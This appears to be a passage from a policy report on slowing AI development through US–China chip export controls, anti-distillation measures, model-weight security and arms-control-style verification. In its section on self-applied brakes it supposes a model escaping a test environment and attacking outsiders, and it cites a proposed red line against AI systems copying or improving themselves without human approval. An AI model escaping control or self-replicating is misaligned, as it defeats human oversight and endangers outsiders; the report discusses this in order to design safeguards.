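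The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. The A800 and H800 kept the speed but had slower connections. In 2023 BIS switched to total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the new limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400 but enough fast memory to run finished models well.

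The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. American orders come first, and China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of each batch. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

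China restricted the trade too. In 2025 its regulators told large technology companies to stop buying H20s, and later to stop buying a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. In January 2026 customs officials blocked H200s, but the government then approved some purchases.

Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family products in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, which could together exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about nine hours. In November, Nvidia's new chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped but did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

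### The rules in late 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent the same chip abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS control such rentals (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). BIS then issued its interim final rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

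The new rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts, and this table lists them with the older controls.

| What a Chinese developer might seek | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips stronger than the H200 | License required, and officials presume they will refuse |
| H200s or weaker restricted chips, shipped from the United States | Case-by-case review |
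| Restricted chips for its subsidiaries in other countries | License required, and officials presume they will refuse |
| Restricted chips through Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | License required, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers |
| Rented chips in a foreign data center | The data center's suppliers need a license if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP |
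| Machines for making advanced chips | License required for many types; the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China |
| Model weights | No specific control, since BIS removed the one in the Diffusion Rule |

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the rental threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 40 days. BIS counts linked data centers together, but a developer could rent from several unconnected ones and stay below the limit at each. The rule applies only if a supplier knows what the chips are for, so it depends on how carefully suppliers question their customers. Because it regulates the chips and not the rental, it appears not to cover data centers inside the United States.

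Congress may tighten the controls further. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills that would do so, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have limited China's chip production. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes on older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and low yields of usable chips.

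However, smuggling has been extensive. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is 70% of the most chips BIS expected Huawei to make in 2025. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by relabeling them.

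Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC in Taiwan, which believed it was making them for another company. Officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that Huawei received more than two million. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 used two of these processors, so Huawei had enough for about a million chips, or five years' output at the rate BIS gave. Estimates of Chinese factories' output are therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers have. Epoch AI attributes at least 1.12 million chips to China, about 5.5% of the world total, but the true number could be much higher.

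Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote vast amounts to research. Developers have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses a weak model and may persuade their government to help. But they said this to Chinese audiences, and their accounts fit the production figures.

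The controls' effect on capability is harder to establish, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without them. They are still only months behind American ones. Chinese developers made up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods. They also rented, smuggled and copied, and the controls may have encouraged all of this.

American companies bear part of the cost. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the 2022 controls will cripple American makers of chip-making machines. It cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found significant costs for the companies whose technology the controls protect.

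### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer benefit from chips it does not have. The developer sends a stronger model many questions and collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. It then discards the poor answers and trains its own model to produce text similar to the rest. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to produce good answers.

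DeepSeek measured the benefit in its paper on R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. It trained a smaller model from Alibaba in two separate ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition when it learned by trial and error, and 72.6% when it learned from R1's answers. The second method used only about 800,000 examples. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, that is four billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at $15 per million.

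In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies shared subscriptions among teams and sent requests through "transfer stations", gray-market services that hide users' locations. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

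Billions of tokens would be a tiny share of the trillions a frontier model learns from, but DeepSeek's experiment shows that this amount can make a large difference at the end of training. The agencies' account of DeepSeek is less convincing, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both came out more than six months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but they can't explain the success of the original R1.

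China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July it had already claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models, CNA reported in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

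The technique is common and not in itself illegal, so the ministry has a point. But American companies' terms restrict customers from using their models to build competitors, and many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

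Informed people disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. In the larger Reuters review that AsiaOne published in November, an American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Kimi K3's results are consistent with distillation having a large but uneven effect. The three agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding, where a developer can easily collect good examples, but trailed them badly on cyberattacks, where American companies block many answers. Moonshot may also have cared more about coding. DeepSeek concluded in its R1 paper that distillation is economical and effective, but that progress beyond the frontier may still require stronger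 base models and more large-scale training. If that is right, distillation can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it.

American companies can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it. If a developer spread four billion tokens over 10,000 accounts, each would use 400,000, which could pass for an ordinary programmer's work. The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The altered answers would spoil the copied data, but they would also mislead honest customers wrongly suspected of distilling.

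During a slowdown, companies can prevent copying more reliably by delaying the release of their strongest models. Outsiders need access to a model to distill it, so a leader that keeps its strongest model inside the company for an extra six months denies them six months of copying, but it also loses six months of revenue from that model. If the company kept using the model for its own research during that time, it would be hiding its progress instead of slowing down.

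### Stealing weights and research secrets

A developer that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. It can run the model, remove its safeguards, train it further or use it for AI research. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should defeat:

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
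| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

A slowdown between rival states needs level 5 security, because a state that expects AI to decide its future could easily spend $1 billion to get the best model. RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level. The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were not meant to stop targeted attacks by the most capable states. Its recent six-week delay, mainly to secure the weights of its next model, suggests the company still saw serious gaps.

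RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, reducing the number of people who can reach them, and ensuring that software can use the weights but not copy them out. The size of the weights also helps defenders. A group of 128 chips that answers users' questions sends out about one megabyte of text per second, as calculated earlier. If its outgoing connection were limited to that rate, a thief would need more than 11 days to extract a one-terabyte model, and users would get no answers in the meantime. At one gigabyte per second, the theft would take 17 minutes.

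Research secrets are much harder to protect than model weights, because an important idea may fit on one page or in an employee's memory. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stricter security might have prevented the copying, but employees who change jobs still take what they know with them. During a slowdown, a hold-out that obtained only the ideas would still need enough chips to use them.

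Tighter security can also hinder outside testing. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute before release, which led some in the British government to fear that American AI protectionism was spreading to companies. According to the same report, the US government had used export controls to temporarily restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. An agreement that relied on foreign inspectors would need to exempt them from such restrictions and provide secure facilities where they could test a model without being able to take it away.

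### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights, any hold-out can download them legally for free, and no later control can take them back. An agreement can forbid new releases, but hold-outs can still start from the best model already released.

Open release also weakens chip controls. Because further training takes little compute, a hold-out with few chips can improve a model it could not have trained from scratch. The Diffusion Rule controlled only closed models, and only those more powerful than the best open one, because controlling weaker ones would have achieved little. As open models improved, the rule would therefore have applied to fewer closed ones.

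The participants could reduce this problem by agreeing to wait before they release model weights. The best open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026. If the participants waited a further six months, hold-outs that rely on open models would be ten months behind. The wait would also give evaluators time to find dangerous abilities before anyone could download the models. But it would need China's consent, because Chinese companies release the strongest open models.

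China would give up a real advantage by limiting open release. Chen and Li report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, Chinese models had been ahead of American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks by early September. These figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare and switch between models. Nearly 200 American startups had also asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The figures and the request show that such a limit would meet resistance in both countries.

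### Whether controls help or hinder a slowdown

Amodei argued for chip controls well before he called for a slowdown. In January 2025, after many people concluded from R1's success that the controls had failed, he argued that they hadn't, because efficient methods let every developer do more with each chip, so a country with more chips would still be ahead. He expected AI that surpasses people at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. Combined with pacing, the controls give American developers time to spend on safety. They also give the United States something to offer China later.

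Until he resigned, Jensen Huang argued for selling Nvidia's chips to China. He said that if Chinese developers buy the chips, they write software for them and Nvidia earns money for research, but if they can't, they help Huawei improve its own products. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but his argument also has some force if the goal is a slowdown, because inspectors could trace Nvidia's chips through the company's records and check their locations, whereas they would need China's help to count Huawei's.

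The next table shows how controls might backfire. Suppose China makes 200,000 AI chips in the first year and, without controls, would import another 500,000 a year. Controls spur Chinese factories to double their output every year, whereas with imports output would grow by only 50% a year. The figures are cumulative.

| Year | China's chips with controls | China's chips with sales | Imported chips that inspectors could trace |
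|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 million | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |
| 2 | 0.6 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 3.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 5 | 6.2 million | 5.1 million | 2.5 million |

In this example, controls leave China with fewer chips than it would have without them for four years, and more from the fifth. Controls would therefore be better for gaining the extra year or two that Amodei wants than the many years that the AI Futures Project considers necessary. China would also have built all of its chips itself, so a treaty signed in the fifth year would have to cover 6.2 million chips that outsiders had never counted.

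The result depends on the assumption that controls make Chinese output grow faster. If output doubled every year with or without controls, controls would always leave China with fewer chips. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and adopted an industrial plan that included chips in 2015, years before the first AI chip controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues in Senate testimony (Allen, 2025) that China's drive for self-reliance did not begin with the controls. Beijing has also refused to let companies buy some chips that the controls allow, which suggests that the drive does not depend on them.

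Some evidence also suggests that the controls added urgency. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells, and that the government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. The controls had made such machines far more valuable to China. The controls probably sped up China's chip industry, but by less than the example assumes. If a slowdown begins in the next year or two, the controls are more likely to help it than hurt it.

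The effect of export controls on trust is a more immediate problem. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the controls are important for preserving America's technological, economic and national security advantages. A Chinese official who reads this may reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down is another way to keep China behind. The suspicion would be stronger if the United States tightened its controls during talks and offered no way for China to get them lifted.

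The third option is to relax controls in exchange for verification. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules, and use their hold on the chip supply to keep dangerous AI from spreading. His model is Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program that offered countries civilian nuclear technology and led to international inspections. In a notable failure of that program, India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium it had made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use before such inspections were standard.

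A similar exchange for AI could start with the H200 rule, which already requires buyers to screen their customers and requires exporters to list remote users. The United States could license a fixed number of chips each year for declared Chinese data centers that accept location checks and inspections. Shipments would stop if China refused an inspection. China would keep the chips it already had, so each shipment should be small enough that China would lose more by missing the next one than it would gain by cheating with the last.

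This offer loses value as Chinese production grows. In the example above, 500,000 imported chips would more than triple China's supply in the first year. In the fifth year, Chinese factories would make 3.2 million chips even with the controls in place, and the same shipment would add only 16%. If the United States intends to trade its controls for verification, it should do so early.

The United States should also avoid trading away its export controls for other concessions before it can trade them for inspections. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that negotiating export controls as part of trade deals risks their long-term credibility. The H20 and H200 deals gave the government a share of the revenue but no way to check what buyers did with the chips. They also gave China reason to expect that it could get chips again without accepting inspections. Frequent policy reversals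 make inspections harder to negotiate too, because China has little reason to open its data centers in return for chips that the United States might withhold a few months later or under the next administration.

For a slowdown, selling chips without conditions is the weakest of the three policies, because it shortens the lead and obtains no information in return. Controls are better while China refuses inspections, and an exchange would be better still, but China may not agree to one. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking features or a backdoor, so it would be hard to persuade them to accept a chip that reports its location to American servers.

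## Negotiating a slowdown between the United States and China

The two governments would have to negotiate any exchange of chips for inspections. They have begun talks, but neither has mentioned slowing AI down in its public account of the talks.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls this agreement modest, which seems right, since neither country was known to be planning to leave that decision to a machine.

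President Trump visited Beijing for a summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the plan for government talks on AI among the summit's most important results. Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

The first round of the AI dialogue took place in September, as part of the regular trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue was meant for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and that the next round would be in November.

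It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of their meeting nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session on AI. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
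|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side would prove it, and all other military uses |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | The agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Which incidents count, and what happens after a warning |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions, according to Trump and Bessent | What "minimum" means |

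None of these agreements limits training, chips or research, and none lets either country inspect anything in the other.

The evidence for the Shenzhen results also comes largely from American accounts. Trump told NBC that the leaders "didn't get into the definition" of minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On American television, Bessent described the military agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically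 for AI.

The incident channel could be the most useful of these results, if the governments fill in the details. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff it or what would follow a warning. The Hugging Face break-in shows why these details matter. OpenAI took days to trace the attack to its own models. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might have spent those days wondering whether the American government was behind it.

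### What each side wants and fears

Trump's position has moved slightly. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). By November he favored minimum guardrails, but the day he expressed that view, he also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

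According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent wants the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release. He also says that American laboratories must keep their lead, because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. Washington therefore wants to cooperate on risks without giving up that lead. Some American experts want more. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued before the September summit that controlling AI will require time above all, and that the two countries could help create that time.

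Xi's public position is friendlier to cooperation than Trump's description of it. According to Li and Yan (2026), in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, Xi said at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate. He wanted them to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control, and said they should not guard against each other. That last remark is probably aimed at export controls. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative likewise combined calls for safety with opposition to technological monopolies and to blocking other countries' development. China thus wants recognition as an equal and access to technology, and fears an agreement that would make its present disadvantage permanent.

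In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One conversation doesn't establish a government's view, but an American negotiator who cites Cold War treaties as a model should expect the same answer.

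Some Chinese scientists have called for much stricter limits on AI than their government has. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is similar to the speed limit Amodei now proposes, so Chinese officials would not be considering a purely American idea. But the signatories did not speak for the Chinese state, and Xi has never publicly accepted a limit on the capabilities of Chinese models.

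### Why equal terms leave China second

The simplest agreement would have both countries stop where they are. Assuming the working figure of a seven-month American lead, this would keep China seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Other terms would divide the advantage differently. The gaps in this table are in months of progress at today's speed.

| Terms | Gap at the start | Gap after a year | What happens later |
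|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 7 | 7 | China stays behind |
| Both go at half speed | 7 | 7 | China stays behind, and now needs 14 months to reach any level the United States has reached |
| The United States goes at half speed, China at three-quarters | 7 | 4 | China draws level after 28 months |
| Both stop at a ceiling three months above the present American level | 7 | 0 | The two remain level |

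Halving both countries' speed of development would double the American lead in time, even though the cut is equal. A common ceiling on capability would suit China best, because the United States would reach it first and have to wait while China caught up. That would end the American lead, which Bessent calls the country's best defense. A ceiling also poses a safety problem, because it has to be low enough to be safe but no lower than the level the United States has already reached.

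Whether China would accept second place depends on what it expects without a deal. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance of catching up within three years and an even chance of falling 20 months behind. Their expected gap is then ten months, so freezing it at seven would be an improvement. If they put the chance of catching up at 80%, the expected gap is four months, and the freeze looks worse than no deal. American leaders make the same calculation from the other side. If each country is optimistic about its own prospects, no freeze can satisfy both unless both think the race is dangerous enough to justify giving up some of the advantage they expect.

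For years China refused to join nuclear arms limits with the United States and Russia, arguing that its own arsenal was much smaller and that the larger powers should cut theirs first. It may be more flexible about AI, because it is only months behind and the danger could come from its own models. But the nuclear precedent supports the view that China will not sign a plain freeze.

### Threats and offers

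Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten it with restrictions. These could apply to what China needs for AI, such as chips, rented computing and access to American models, or to trade more widely.

A threat has to be large enough and believable. Suppose a slowdown would leave China 3 points worse off than racing freely, and full throttling by the United States would leave it 5 points worse off. If China is sure that the United States would carry out the threat, it does better to agree. If it sees only a 50% chance, it expects to lose 2.5 points on average by refusing, so it refuses. China does better to agree only if it thinks the chance is above 60%.

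The United States has already carried out part of this threat. If its present controls account for 2 of the 5 points, only 3 are left, which just equals what China would lose by slowing down, even if China is certain the threat would be carried out. Offering to lift the existing controls in return for a slowdown restores the full difference of 5. The plan therefore works better as an exchange than as an ultimatum, but China has to believe the offer, and four years of changes to the chip rules have given it good reason to doubt it.

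Some of the pressure may also be weaker than it looks. Bessent himself describes "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, as the country builds its own chips, so threatening to withhold H200s will achieve little. Withholding chipmaking machines, spare parts and high-bandwidth memory would probably hurt China more, though the Netherlands and South Korea would have to help.

China can restrict trade too. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which are metals used in motors, missiles and electronics, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped bring about the current trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the supply of rare earths was still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting. A wide trade war would hurt American voters every week, while they would struggle to see the benefit of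 a safer AI race. A threat limited to AI inputs is therefore more believable, and if the talks fail, carrying it out at least lengthens the American lead.

Putting Bessent and He in charge of the AI dialogue makes such an exchange easier, because they also negotiate tariffs and chips. But it also means that trade disputes, such as those over soybeans, could disrupt the dialogue.

### Slowing down without a treaty

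The two governments could also try to agree on when to slow down, with each responsible for its own slowdown. They would list warning signs, such as a model that escapes a test environment and attacks outsiders, or AI systems that carry out most of a laboratory's research. Each country would prepare the legal powers and technical means to stop training quickly. If a warning sign appeared in one country, that country would stop training and inform the other through the incident channel.

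An agreement under which each government stops its own dangerous AI systems needs little trust, because each government is mainly protecting itself from its own models. A Chinese official who fears losing control of a Chinese system has a reason to stop it whatever the United States does. The agreement also needs no inspectors, so the two countries could start soon. Preparing for it would be useful in any case, because the United States government has no general power to halt a dangerous training run and would need one under any stricter agreement.

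Self-applied brakes are weak when a country sees the warning sign but would rather continue, because its rival might never find out. If a government notices 80% of the serious signs in its own laboratories and reports half of those, its rival hears about 40%. A country that receives no reports can't tell whether there was anything to report. A report may also reveal a new capability and lead the rival to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Self-applied brakes can work in the trust dilemma described at the start, where each side prefers to stop if the other does, but they can't restrain a country that would rather keep racing while its rival stops.

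The AI Futures Project would go further and have the United States pause first, partly as a signal, and then negotiate. History offers three very different results for this kind of gesture, all from nuclear testing:

- In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded.
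- In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Eight weeks later the three countries signed a treaty.
- In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to join. It kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months.

Kennedy's gesture came after years of work on draft treaties, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away. An American AI pause in 2027 would have neither advantage. China might see only that new products had stopped appearing, which wouldn't show whether research had stopped. To make the pause more visible, the United States could invite Chinese observers to monitor power and network traffic at a few large data centers without exposing any code.

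The pause also uses up the lead that makes waiting possible. If the United States stopped completely and China kept its pace, a seven-month American lead would shrink to four months after three months of talks, and to one month after six. Negotiators took six years to produce the INF Treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. A fixed pause of perhaps two or three months, announced after private talks have produced a draft, would be a more reasonable gamble than an open-ended pause at the start of talks. The AI Futures Project would answer that waiting for a draft may take too long. If it is right about how close the danger is, losing some of the lead is the smaller risk.

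### Small first steps

Most advisers to the two governments propose something more modest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "limited and strategic" sharing of information about threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. It notes that frontier safety research is newer in China than in the United States, so China would gain from the exchange. The Caixin commentary suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a model. Bessent's wish to compare testing methods fits both proposals.

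Sharing even safety research with a rival is risky, because a test for a dangerous ability can also show how to build it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares research areas by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. It finds verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable areas. A power meter that detects training, for example, does little to make anyone's model more capable.

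The joint paper that Shih and colleagues published on 24 November is itself such a step, since its American, European and Chinese authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, two well-known Chinese scholars of international relations. It groups the possible checks into three approaches, which correspond roughly to methods described in earlier sections:

| Approach | Methods of this kind | Main obstacle between rivals |
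|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors, auditors, interviews, review of records | Access to staff and secrets |
| Proof | Re-running a sample of declared work, cryptographic proofs | Cost, and proving that nothing is missing |
| Infrastructure | Chip counts, network taps, power meters, chips with built-in checks | Trust in equipment that the other side made |

All three mechanisms could help verify a claim such as "this data center trained no new model in June." Inspectors would check the building for hidden cables, while other verifiers would check meter readings for the pattern of training and re-run the declared work to test it. The paper describes these mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for joint research that both sides can trust.

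Such research has helped before. In 1986 a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake monitors near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure the force of a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The results helped the two governments agree on how to verify compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not ratified, and it entered into force in 1990.

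An AI version could begin with a few hundred older chips in a neutral country. One team would try to hide a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they would swap roles. The exercise would also teach both sides to hide training runs better, but each could learn that alone. The exercise can't delay AI development, and Harack and colleagues estimate that a verification program for rules on computation would take five years, while Amodei expects the danger within one. The program is worth starting now, alongside a faster measure.

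### Reasons to expect little

Sceptics can point to China's habit of refusing or suspending talks in protest. Its defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan at both the Washington and the Shenzhen meetings, so a crisis over the island could shut down the AI channel when the two militaries most needed it.

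The United States is hardly more reliable. Trump's administration announced tighter chip controls three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. An agreement on AI would need to last through several changes of government, and a president can leave most international agreements without Congress's approval.

The Asia Society paper adds that concerns about intent, access, verification and security can undermine any discussion of AI safety while the two countries compete over chips, markets and military uses. A dialogue could even do harm if each government used it to learn about the other's models or to calm the public while continuing to race.

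These are strong reasons to doubt that the present dialogue will produce a slowdown by itself, but weaker reasons not to talk. Washington and Moscow signed their most useful treaties while each had thousands of warheads pointed at the other. They didn't need to trust each other's intentions, because both feared nuclear war and had a way to check compliance. In 2026, it is less certain that American and Chinese leaders share a similar fear of advanced AI than that they could verify an agreement. An AI incident that caused great damage could change attitudes within days, and a government with a tested verification plan could then use the opportunity to negotiate a slowdown.

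### What arms control teaches

Amodo credits verification technologies with enabling "extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear development. The record of that coordination is good in some cases and terrible in others, and the details of each case explain much of the difference.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. Each side could at first make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and the host had to bring inspectors to the chosen site within nine hours. Each side also had up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to monitor what left.

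The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one from the outside. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine that imaged only enough of each missile to tell the two apart. The same approach would suit AI. An inspector who measures a data center's power use and outgoing traffic can answer a narrow question about training without learning how the owner's model works.

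Inspections under an AI agreement should last at least as long as its limits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on missiles continued. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and inspectors no longer had the right to check. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

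International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards resemble a chip registry. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a country could quickly turn it into a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, the goal is a year. An AI agreement could set its deadlines in the same way, with constant monitoring of clusters that could complete a forbidden run in days and less frequent visits to smaller ones.

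In Iraq, such a system missed a large secret nuclear weapons program, which inspectors discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Part of the program was at a site the IAEA had been visiting regularly, but the agency had checked only the declared buildings and had no practical way to look into the others. In 1997 it introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. The protocol applies only to countries that choose to accept it.

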